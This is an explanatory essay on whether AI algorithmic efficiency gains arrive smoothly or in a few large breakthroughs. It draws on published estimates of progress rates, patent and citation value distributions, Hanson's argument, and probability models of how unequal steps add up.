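# Smooth Trends and Breakthroughs in AI Algorithmic Progress

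## What algorithmic progress is and what "smooth" and "lumpy" mean

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in methods and data that reduces the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats algorithmic advances as one of three inputs to AI progress, along with computing power and data. Measurements over time rarely separate better algorithms from better training data, so some researchers prefer the term "software progress" for the two together, but most writers use the terms interchangeably.

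By most estimates, algorithmic progress reduces required computation several-fold every year. Researchers agree much less about where the reduction comes from. In the "smooth" view, it is the sum of hundreds of small refinements, while in the "lumpy" view, most of it came from a few inventions, above all the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Both terms need some other vocabulary to define precisely.

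### Compute, gains and logarithms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication). It has grown about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. In an example that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave in January 2025, an innovation with a gain of 2x lets a developer reach a score of 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain formally. If training with a new method A′ on C/f(C) operations matches training with an old method A on C operations,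 then f(C) is the gain. The gain is written as a function of C because some innovations have larger gains when a developer uses more compute, and for those a single figure such as "2x" holds at only one scale.

Suppose a model costs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and two innovations arrive, one worth 2x and one worth 1.5x.

| | Gain | Compute still needed (FLOP) | Log gain (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First innovation | 2x | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.301 |
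| Second innovation | 1.5x | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.176 |
| Both | 2 × 1.5 = 3x | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.301 + 0.176 = 0.477 |

The gains multiply, so their base-10 logarithms, called log gains, add. A log gain of 1 is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. Each innovation's share of the total is its log gain divided by the total log gain. Here the 2x innovation has a log gain of 0.301 and the combined 3x gain has a log gain of 0.477, so the 2x innovation supplied 63% of the total. This assumes that the two innovations do not overlap. Real ones sometimes do, and Gundlach and colleagues got a smaller gain from a package of improvements than the product of the individual gains, so these shares are approximate.

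### From the LSTM to the transformer

A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. According to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), the best language models in 2012 were small recurrent networks that struggled to form coherent sentences. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary, a fixed-length list of numbers, after each word. The leading design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which uses learned gates to control how much of the summary the network erases at each word, how much it adds, and how much it uses for the next prediction.

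The design has two drawbacks. Information from the beginning of a long passage can be lost, because the network stores it in a summary of fixed size that is updated hundreds of times. The updates also have to happen in order, so a chip cannot work on the 500th word until it has finished the 499th.

The transformer, which appeared in 2017, uses an operation called attention instead of a running summary. For each word in a passage, it computes a weight for every earlier word and draws information directly from the words with high weights. During training, the highly parallel chips that developers use for large models can do this for all the words in a passage at once. Within a few years the transformer had replaced the LSTM in language modelling.

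### The measured pace

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses published results from 2012 to 2023 for about 231 usable language models, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. It then assumes that each year multiplies the "effective" size and the "effective" data by a constant factor, as if the developer had a bigger budget, and estimates that factor from the published results.

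Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about a 2.7x gain a year. Extending that rate over 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of roughly 22,000x, a figure that later papers often attach to 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation because their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000x. Over the same years, physical training compute grew about a millionfold.

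Ho and colleagues assumed a constant yearly factor of improvement in this estimate, so its even trend is not evidence that progress was smooth. They did run one test of whether the rate differed before and after a chosen year. A cutoff at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, showed a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards. Other cutoffs showed little difference, though Ho and colleagues considered their data too limited to rule out weaker changes of pace. In a separate variant, they estimated the transformer's own gain at 7.2x, with an interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. The central estimate is a fifth of the total log gain over nine years, or nearly two years of average progress.

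Anson Ho, one of the paper's two lead authors, returned to the question in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. His best guess is that algorithmic progress is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, counting the compute for all stages of training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions. He says the evidence is poor and gives a reason to doubt his own estimate. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of a million, although their designs look fairly similar. Better data could explain part of the gap, as could a few inventions that help more as compute grows.

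Other recent estimates vary even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one capability scale and estimates the trend both with a statistical model and by comparing pairs of models directly. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls.

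| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Own experiments, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57x |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit, language models 2012–2023 | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.4x) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical fit | 6x (2x to 50x) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison of models | About 10x (2x to 400x) |
| Epoch AI post | Anson Ho's judgement | 10x (2x to 50x) |
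| MIRI | Trend lines at fixed capability levels | About 60x |

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually take it to be whatever improvement remains after they subtract the effect of extra compute, much as economists treat productivity growth as the part of output growth that labour and capital fail to explain. Any error in estimating the effect of compute therefore also affects the estimate of algorithmic progress. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The open-source project nanochat matches the performance of GPT-2, from 2019, for about $73 of computing instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes splits this into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering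 optimisations and 8x from better data. The 600-fold figure comes from two reported prices, but the split is his guess. If hardware accounted for 12x instead of 6x, the combined contribution of the other factors would be half as large.

Data are also scarce. Companies often do not publish how much compute a model took, and benchmarks saturate too fast to support a long series. A trend fitted to only a few points can then be absurdly steep. Ho's post gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4 and reached similar scores with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year.

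The statistical approach has a different weakness, because Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all laboratories at a given date are equally skilled. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that a developer's choice of compute may depend on the quality of its methods, which the data do not record. If the laboratories with the best methods also buy the most compute, the fit will attribute to compute some improvements that came from the methods, and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. The estimate will be too high if developers with small budgets have the best methods. Ho concedes that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate, and calls the objection potentially devastating.

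Epoch AI's *revisiting algorithmic progress* also shows that the measured pace can vary about tenfold with the benchmark and the performance threshold. An easy threshold makes better algorithms look unimportant, because the old methods would soon have reached it with more compute alone. A hard threshold makes them look very important, because the old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach it. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that people use "the gain" for both the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance and the compute that 2024 methods save in matching 2020 performance, though the two may differ.

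The estimates in the table therefore differ partly because they measure different quantities. Patel and Han used models too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and scored them on fairly easy tests. MIRI's figure is for catching up to the frontier, which may well be faster than advancing it. Ho argues for "several times per year" because different approaches are all consistent with it. That is reasonable, but the approaches share much of their data and several assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

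### Size, evenness and predictability

Discussions of smooth and lumpy progress tend to run three questions together. They have separate answers.

Progress is lumpy when a few innovations supply a large share of the total log gain. Amodei says laboratories find many gains of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and occasionally one of about 10x. On a log scale, one 10x gain equals nearly thirteen 1.2x gains. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they could account for to a few changes. From here on, "breakthrough" means a single innovation that gives a gain of at least 10x at the scale of the largest models of its day.

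**How even is the yearly trend?** A trend is smooth when its yearly log gains vary little around their average. This is a property of the yearly totals, and very unequal steps can produce equal totals:

Year 1: 2.5 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 ≈ 3.0
Year 2: 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 2.5 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 ≈ 3.0

One innovation in seven supplies 84% of the log gain, so progress is clearly lumpy, yet the trend is a steady 3x a year. It stays steady only if one large innovation arrives every year. A year with none would bring a 1.2x gain, and a year with two would bring 7.5x.

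Some of the published disagreement is only apparent. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote Katja Grace's 2013 survey of fields such as chess programs and optimisation software, which found improvements forming "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise describes a decade of steady exponential gains in AI. Both claims are about yearly totals, so they are compatible with a finding that a few inventions account for most of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues, however, suspect that progress itself came in bursts, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. This claim about evenness cannot be tested with a model that assumes a constant rate.

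A smooth past trend does not settle how predictable the next few years are. Even if the trend stays perfectly smooth, three years of progress would give a gain of about 6x at the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval (halving every 14.3 months) and 256x at the fast end (halving every 4.5 months). A trend can also be smooth because of something that later stops, such as rapid growth in training compute. A lumpy process may still be predictable enough for planning. If someone knew how often large innovations arrive and how large they are, they could give a forecast range that was wide but correct.

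### What depends on the answer

Competition between laboratories is the most direct case. A laboratory that kept a 10x breakthrough to itself would be about two years ahead in efficiency if the rest of the field improved at 3x a year, or one year ahead if the field improved at 10x a year. Many small improvements can also add up to a lead, but each accounts for only a little of it, and rivals are likely to find their own. How long a large invention keeps a laboratory ahead depends largely on how easily others can copy it. Ho notes that where copying is easy, a second laboratory catches up shortly after the first one's breakthrough.

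Byrnes connects the question to an older argument about how abruptly AI might surpass human ability. One side holds that people working on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, apart from occasional paradigm changes. The other expects a great many improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans toward the first view and expects a sudden jump after a future paradigm change, though he does not consider the history of language models strong evidence either way.

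Some proposals for regulating AI would subject training runs above a compute threshold to oversight. *The Closing Window* (2026), citing estimates of algorithmic progress from 3x to 60x a year, points out that regulators would have to keep lowering such a threshold, and that at some point developers could train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If progress followed a steady trend of known speed, officials could schedule the reductions in advance. But a breakthrough could make the threshold obsolete within months, and early experiments might give no warning because, as Gundlach and colleagues caution, an invention whose gain grows with compute can look modest in a small test.

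Finally, forecasters have to decide how wide a range to give. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could set off self-sustaining acceleration with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. This happened in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs combined. His equations have technology improving continuously, so forecasters would have to add any allowance for sudden breakthroughs separately.

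## How unequal inventions are in value

Whether progress is lumpy depends on how unequal the individual steps are. Economists were collecting evidence on this for inventions long before language models existed, though they measured money and citations instead of compute. In their data, the most valuable tenth of inventions usually accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the returns. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, still cites research on innovation to argue that AI progress is probably no lumpier than progress elsewhere. His argument depends partly on the shape of a distribution, so some statistics come first.

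### Lognormal and Pareto distributions

Inventions vary much more in value than people do in height. A bell curve describes height, and the tallest person in a crowd is not much taller than average. Researchers usually describe the values of inventions with one of two other distributions.

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its natural logarithm follows a bell curve. How unequal the values are depends only on σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm. The top tenth of values makes up a share Φ(σ − 1.28) of the total, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. That share is 39% for σ = 1 and 76% for σ = 2.

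Lognormal distributions arise when many random factors are multiplied together. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, describe a starting value V₀ that is multiplied by an independent random factor every month. The logarithm of the final value is the logarithm of V₀ plus a long sum of random terms, and such sums tend towards a bell curve.

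In a Pareto distribution, the number N of inventions worth at least V is

N = kV⁻ᵃ

where k sets the scale and the exponent a is the tail index. With a = 2, inventions worth at least ten times as much are a hundred times rarer. With a = 1 they are ten times rarer, and with a = 0.5 only about three times rarer. At a tail index of 2 or below the distribution has no finite variance, and at 1 or below it has no finite mean either. The average of a sample then never settles as the sample grows, because sooner or later an invention turns up that is worth as much as a large part of all the earlier ones together. A lognormal always has a finite mean, however large σ is.

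### Estimating the tail index

The simplest method is to rank the inventions by value and plot rank against value on logarithmic axes. Pareto data fall on a straight line with slope −a, while lognormal data bend gradually downwards.

The Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975, replaces the ruler with a formula. It takes the k largest values and compares each with the next value below them, which serves as the cut-off:

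a = k / [ln(V₁/Vₖ₊₁) + ln(V₂/Vₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Vₖ/Vₖ₊₁)]

Suppose the five largest values in a sample are 80, 40, 20, 15 and 10. With 10 as the cut-off, the ratios to it are 8, 4, 2 and 1.5, their logarithms add up to 4.56, and a = 4/4.56 = 0.88. The standard error is roughly a/√k, here 0.44, so an estimate from four values is very imprecise. Lowering the cut-off reduces the noise by adding more values, but it also adds inventions from the middle of the distribution, where the Pareto formula may not hold.

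Lognormal and Pareto distributions are hard to tell apart because they differ most in the far tail, where data are scarcest. In Scherer and colleagues' sample of 772 German inventions, the top tenth holds 88% of the value. A lognormal with that share has a σ of about 2.46. Its slope on the logarithmic graph steepens from 0.71 at the 90th percentile to 1.08 at the 99th, whereas a Pareto slope would stay constant. But only about eight of the inventions lie above the 99th percentile, and a slope estimated from eight values has a standard error of about a third of the estimate.

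A visible bend does not rule out a Pareto distribution either. In a simulation, Scherer and colleagues drew values from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.5, then let neighbouring inventions raise or lower one another's value, as complementary or competing patents do. This interaction put a distinct bend in the otherwise straight line.

### What inventions earned

Much of the evidence comes from a survey of patent owners. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Inventions* (Harhoff, Narin and colleagues, 1999) reports estimates of the private economic value of 964 inventions made in Germany and the United States. The owners had paid German renewal fees on all of them, totaling DM 16,075 per patent, until the patents expired in 1995. The sample therefore leaves out the many patents that owners judged not worth the fees. Including those near-worthless patents would make the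 distribution even more unequal.

Scherer and colleagues analysed the German and American inventions separately, along with data on licence income, start-up investments and drug profits. They estimated the tail index by fitting a straight line to roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample.

| Data set | Observations | Share of the top tenth | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| German inventions, patent survey | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
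| US inventions, patent survey | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patent licences of six US universities, four separate years | 350–466 | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Venture-backed start-ups, first set | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Venture-backed start-ups, second set | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
| High-technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
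| New drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Only the drugs have a tail index above 1. Scherer and colleagues suspect that the drug figures understate the inequality, because the estimates assume the same profit margin for every drug and best-sellers probably had higher margins. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) conclude from the same evidence that total returns vary substantially even for a very large portfolio of projects.

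Some of this inequality builds up after the invention exists. Scherer and colleagues tracked a hypothetical $1,000 investment in each of the 110 companies that had gone public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995 the investments were worth $534,580, and three companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen) accounted for 39% of that. Among the top quarter of surviving companies, the tail index fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995 as share prices drifted apart. Luck in development explains less of the inequality. When Scherer and colleagues simulated projects with equal profit potential that differed only in their odds of technical success, market launch and financial success, the top tenth earned 24% of the profit. They infer that the opportunities themselves are probably very unequal.

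Estimates based on renewal decisions are somewhat lower. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reproduces the economist Ariel Pakes's estimates that the top tenth of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in Britain and 47% in Germany. The method probably matters more than the country. An owner who pays every renewal fee shows only that the patent was worth more than the fees, so estimates of the best patents' value depend on the distribution the researcher assumes.

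Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, measured how heavy the tails are in Harvard's licence revenues, owners' valuations from the Netherlands and Britain, and citations to European and American patents. They made most of their estimates with the Hill estimator, using a statistical procedure to choose the cut-offs from the data. They agree with Scherer and colleagues that the distributions look lognormal overall, but argue that the tails are heavier than a lognormal allows. The tail index was about 0.6 to 1 for the monetary data, so the mean may not exist, and 3 to 5 for citations.

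The largest data set covers 1.8 million patents that American companies received between 1926 and 2010. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) estimated each patent's value from the company's share price. They subtracted the market's return from the share's return over the three days from the patent's issue, used a statistical model to separate the part due to the patent from noise, and multiplied that part by the company's market value. They then divided the result by 0.44, because investors already expected about 56% of applications to succeed. In 1982 dollars, the mean patent was worth $10.4 million, the median $3.2 million and the 99th percentile $121 million.

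A lognormal with this mean and median puts the 99th percentile at about $113 million, close to the estimate, and gives the top tenth of patents 60% of the value. This match is weaker independent support for the lognormal than it seems. The part of the share return that Kogan and colleagues attribute to the patent varies only about tenfold between the 1st and 99th percentiles, from 0.11% to 1.07%, while the dollar values vary about ten-thousandfold. Most of the inequality in dollars must therefore come from differences in company size and from splitting the value equally when a company received several patents on one day. The survey and licence data are better evidence of how unequal individual inventions are, despite their small samples.

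### Hanson's argument

Hanson made his case on his blog, Overcoming Bias, during a dispute with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about the Go program AlphaGo Zero. He asked whether one AI team could jump far ahead of all the others, and reasoned that this would be likely only if AI progress came in unusually few, large advances. In most fields, he says, many small innovations supply most of the value of innovation. Larger advances attract more citations, and the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape in every field. If machine learning depended much more on large advances than other research does, citations should therefore be spread unusually unequally among its papers. Hanson expected that they would not be, but said the test could change his mind.

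The patent data contradict his claim about small innovations, at least if value means money. Nine-tenths of inventions are indeed small, but they earn between 7% and 52% of the total in the samples above. In the survey data, value is concentrated even within the top tenth. A lognormal distribution with σ = 2.46 puts 55% of the value of the 772 German inventions in about eight of them.

Hanson could reply in two ways. First, patents and licences leave out the many small adjustments that engineers make without applying for a patent, and these may add up to a great deal. Second, as he says in AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, big insights usually need many small matching ones before they work, so a patent on a big insight may earn money that the small ones helped to produce. Both replies are plausible, but nobody has measured the value they concern, so the claim that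 small innovations supply most of the value remains unproven.

In the same interview he gives the example of locomotives, whose best speed or energy efficiency rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, with the biggest jumps a small fraction of the total improvement. Such a record measures performance instead of earnings, so it is closer to the question for AI. It also combines the effects of many inventions, which can be very unequal even if the total rises smoothly.

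### Do citations look alike in every field?

Hanson's claim about citations rests on a well-known finding from *Universality of citation distributions*. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) divided each article's citations by the average for its discipline, so that 30 citations in a field that averages 10 count the same as 6 in a field that averages 2. After this adjustment, the distributions from different disciplines, and from different years within one field, fell on a single curve.

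Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) later repeated the comparison on a large scale in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* and concluded that the claim of universality was not warranted. Many fields had fairly similar distributions, but quite a few did not.

The Gini coefficient, a common measure of this inequality, runs from 0, when every paper has the same number of citations, to nearly 1, when one paper has them all. *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (2011) gives 1.3 as a typical value of σ² for citations. That makes σ about 1.14 and the Gini coefficient 0.58, with 44% of citations going to the top tenth of papers and 12% to the top hundredth. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) also gives an average of 0.58 across journals, with a spread of ±0.15. For computer science, *The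 skewness of computer science* (2009) found 0.73 among journal papers and still more inequality among conference papers. Differences in method account for some of this variation, since a Gini coefficient depends on how long the researchers counted citations and whether they included uncited papers. Even so, the coefficient varies too much to be called "nearly constant".

### From citations to the size of an advance

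The test also works only if citations grow with the size of the advance. Several studies support a link between citations and value. Harhoff and colleagues found that the more valuable an owner considered an invention, the more citations its patent later received. Trajtenberg's 1990 study of CT scanners found that patent counts weighted by citations closely followed independent estimates of the scanners' benefit to society, while simple counts reflected only research spending.

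However, citations track value too loosely to measure how large the biggest advances are. Kogan and colleagues found that patents were worth 0.1% to 3.2% more for each additional citation. The median patent in their sample had 5 citations and the patent at the 90th percentile had 24. That difference of 19 citations would predict at most a 1.8-fold difference in value, yet the dollar values at those two percentiles differ nearly sevenfold. Their paper gives the example of an IBM patent on a system for reserving aircraft toilets, which ranked in the top fifth of its year by citations although IBM later stopped paying to keep it.

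Citations also compress differences in value, as Silverberg and Verspagen's tail indices imply. Raising a Pareto quantity to a power b divides its tail index by b. If value has a tail index of 0.8 and citations have one of 4, citations would grow only as the fifth root of value, even if both ranked inventions in the same order. An invention worth ten times as much would get about 1.6 times as many citations. This calculation is rough because the money and citation data cover different inventions, but it suggests that a field could be much lumpier than its neighbours and look only slightly different in its citations.

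Hanson considered an extreme version of this objection, in which citations depend only on an advance's rank within its field. Every field would then have the same citation distribution, however unequal its advances were. He thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence for it. But the citation model he quotes from *Science* partly explains how it could happen. In that model, the more citations a paper has, the more likely it is to receive another, and this feedback operates in every field whatever the size of the advances. Readers of the blog also objected that companies may keep their largest advances secret. Hanson replied that people who call machine learning lumpy point to published results, so there is enough published work to test. That is a fair answer to those people, but the unpublished work could still be lumpier.

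### Citations in machine learning

The closest thing to Hanson's test so far is *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which covers computer science as a whole. It analysed 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 and calculated the Gini coefficient of the citations that papers received each year. The coefficient stayed near 0.60 until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, then rose to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. If citations are lognormally distributed, the share going to the most-cited tenth of papers rose from about 46% to 56% at the peak.

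The rise in inequality is modest and may not contradict Hanson, who predicted only that recent machine learning would not be *much* more unequal than most research. A coefficient of 0.69 is within the range that other researchers have found for individual journals and universities.

The cause is also uncertain. Over the same years AI grew from 40% to more than 55% of computer-science papers, and Lu and colleagues did not divide citation counts by each subfield's average. A change in the mix of subfields can therefore raise the coefficient even if inequality within each one stays the same. Machine-learning researchers also release much of their work as preprints, and *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) found more citation inequality among preprints than among journal papers. The baseline is also short, because citation records before 2012 are incomplete.

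Lu and colleagues interpret the rise as a narrowing of attention. More than half of the researchers who changed subfield moved into AI, and the keywords of new papers became more concentrated after 2017. But keyword concentration did not change after 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet began the deep-learning boom. So this kind of measure can miss a large advance, and it can also rise because researchers crowd into a popular topic.

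As a more direct test, Hanson suggested checking whether patent values are more unequal in computing than in other fields. None of the patent studies above examines machine learning separately, and Kogan and colleagues' data end in 2010.

### Why money and citations are not efficiency

The financial value of a compute-equivalent gain depends on more than its size. A 2x gain is worth a hundred times as much to a developer that spends $1 billion on training as to one that spends $10 million. Kogan and colleagues note that a patent on a minor scientific advance can be worth a great deal if it keeps competitors out. An inventor who publishes a large gain for anyone to use may earn nothing from it.

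Efficiency gains also differ from dollars in that they multiply across inventions, so only their logs add up. If the gains themselves (such as 1.5x) followed a Pareto distribution starting at 1x, their logs would follow an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail, and the top tenth of innovations would supply 33% of the total log gain whatever the tail index. If instead the log gains had the tail index that Silverberg and Verspagen found for money, a handful of innovations would supply most of the progress. The patent data are not enough to tell which case holds, because an invention's earnings are proportional to neither its gain nor its log gain.

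## When many unequal steps add up to a smooth trend

Very unequal steps add up to a steady yearly trend if the large ones happen to arrive at regular intervals. If the steps arrive at random instead, a simple probability model gives a rough idea of how many are needed for a steady trend. In this model, each step adds its log gain to a running total.

### Random arrivals

Let λ be the average number of innovations a year, and let X be the log gain of one innovation, drawn each time from the same distribution. Arrivals are independent, so a busy spring makes the summer neither busier nor quieter. Over T years,

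average total log gain = λT × (mean of X)

variance of the total = λT × (mean of X²)

To see why, we can divide the T years into slices so short that each holds at most one innovation. A slice of length d holds one with probability λd, so its average log gain is λd × (mean of X) and its average squared log gain is λd × (mean of X²). The variance of a slice is the second figure minus the square of the first, and that square is negligible because it shrinks with d². The averages add up across slices, and so do the variances because the slices are independent.

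The mean square of X appears in the variance because the number of innovations is random too. Even if every innovation gave exactly a 2x gain, some years would bring more of them than others.

Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative variation of the total:

relative variation = R / √(λT), where R = √(mean of X²) / (mean of X)

Here λT is the expected number of steps. R is 1 if all steps are equal and rises as they become more unequal. With equal steps, the total typically differs from its average by 20% when 25 steps are expected, by 10% with 100 steps and by 5% with 400. If R is 3, the same steadiness takes nine times as many steps. So unequal inventions can still produce a smooth trend, but it takes more of them.

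### Amodei's size classes

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* describes gains of about 1.2x, 2x and 10x, but indicates how often they occur only with words such as "frequently" and "every once in a while". Amodei, who wrote the essay, guesses at a total of about 4x a year, up from the 1.68x that his team estimated in 2020. The rates in the table below are illustrative and were chosen to give a total near his.

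| Gain | Number per year | Log gain (base 10) | Contribution to yearly average | Contribution to yearly variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 3 | 0.079 | 0.238 (40%) | 0.019 (7%) |
| 2x | 0.5 | 0.301 | 0.151 (26%) | 0.045 (17%) |
| 10x | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 (34%) | 0.200 (76%) |
| All | 3.7 | | 0.588, or 3.9x | 0.264 |

The 10x gains account for a third of the average yearly log gain and three quarters of its variance, although one arrives only every five years. The standard deviation of a year's log gain is √0.264 = 0.51, which is 87% of the average. Nearly four innovations arrive each year, but relative to its average, the total varies as much as it would with only 1.3 equal-sized innovations a year.

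Individual years therefore differ greatly from a steady 3.9x gain. About four years in five have no 10x gain, and those years bring 2.4x on average. A year with exactly one 10x gain brings 24x. The unevenness shrinks slowly over longer periods, from 87% over one year to 44% over four years and 22% over sixteen.

Amodei argued that DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024, was an expected point on the existing trend of falling costs. He estimated that a model that cost about 8x less to train than American models from a year earlier would have been on trend, with 4x due to a year's progress and 2x to DeepSeek-V3's lower performance. He may well be right, but in the example above, any yearly gain between 1.2x and 13x lies within one standard deviation of the average, so one release is a weak test of any trend.

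The mix of small and large gains is also hard to infer from the average rate. If the rates in the table were instead five 1.2x gains a year, a 2x gain every two years and a 10x gain every twenty years, the total would still be 3.9x a year, but the 10x gains would then supply 8% of the average and 39% of the variance. The probability of a decade without any 10x gain would be 61% under these new rates and 14% under the original ones. Observing such a decade would therefore favour the new rates by a factor of between four and five, which is far from decisive.

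There may also be fewer small gains than laboratories believe. In the model, every step adds to the total permanently, but Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes a case where this would fail. A company buys more chips, the chips spend more time waiting for one another, and the share of their theoretical speed that the company uses drops from 60% to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. They may record this as a 1.5x gain, though it only reverses the earlier loss. The gains from such work are also limited, because no company can use more than 100% of a chip's speed.

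Byrnes thinks that Amodei's figure implies a gain of at least 3,000x over seven years and probably includes many repairs of this kind. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, total less than 10x. He adds that he has no experience training language models, while Amodei has a great deal. Amodei's total may also include better data, which Byrnes counts separately. Still, if many of the 1.2x gains are repairs, the large gains account for a bigger share of lasting progress.

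### When the largest step does not average out

Pareto-distributed log gains have a finite variance only if their tail index a is above 2. In that case, the relative variation of their sum falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

With a between 1 and 2, only the average is finite, and a rule of thumb gives the share of the largest step. Take n steps, none smaller than 1 unit. About n × V⁻ᵃ of them are worth V or more. The largest is typically near the value at which this number equals one, which is V = n^(1/a). The total is about n times the average step, a/(a − 1). Dividing the first by the second gives

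share of the largest step ≈ ((a − 1)/a) × n^(1/a − 1)

For a = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so it takes eight times as many steps to halve the largest step's share. For a = 1.2 it takes 64 times as many.

At a = 1 the average is infinite too and the formula breaks down. The largest step's share of the total then falls only as 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. When a is below 1, the share does not shrink to zero, however many steps there are. If a = 0.5, a sample ten times as large has a largest step about a hundred times as large, but the total also grows about a hundredfold, so the largest step keeps its share. D. A. Darling's 1952 paper *The influence of the maximum term in the addition of independent random variables* analysed sums dominated by their largest term.

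| Tail index of the log gains | Largest of 100 steps | Largest of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 22% | 11% |
| 0.5 | At least half, on average | At least half, on average |

If all steps were equal, each would contribute 1% of the total with 100 steps and 0.01% with 10,000. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples with Regularly Varying Tail* (Nguyen, 2018) proved that for large samples, the largest term's share of the sum always falls as the tail index rises.

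The rule of thumb tends to underestimate the largest step's share when tails are heavy, because the largest step exceeds n^(1/a) in about 63% of samples, sometimes by a large factor. For 100 steps with a = 1.5, the average share is roughly twice the 7% in the table, and in one sample in ten the largest step makes up more than a quarter of the total. Two fields with the same tail index could therefore have quite different histories, one that looks smooth and another that looks built on a single invention.

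The same failure of averaging occurs in economics. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) asked whether the ups and downs of individual companies could move a whole economy. The traditional answer was no, because if a million equal companies each had output that varied independently by 12% a year, total output would vary by only 12%/√1,000,000, or 0.012%, while real economies vary by about 1%.

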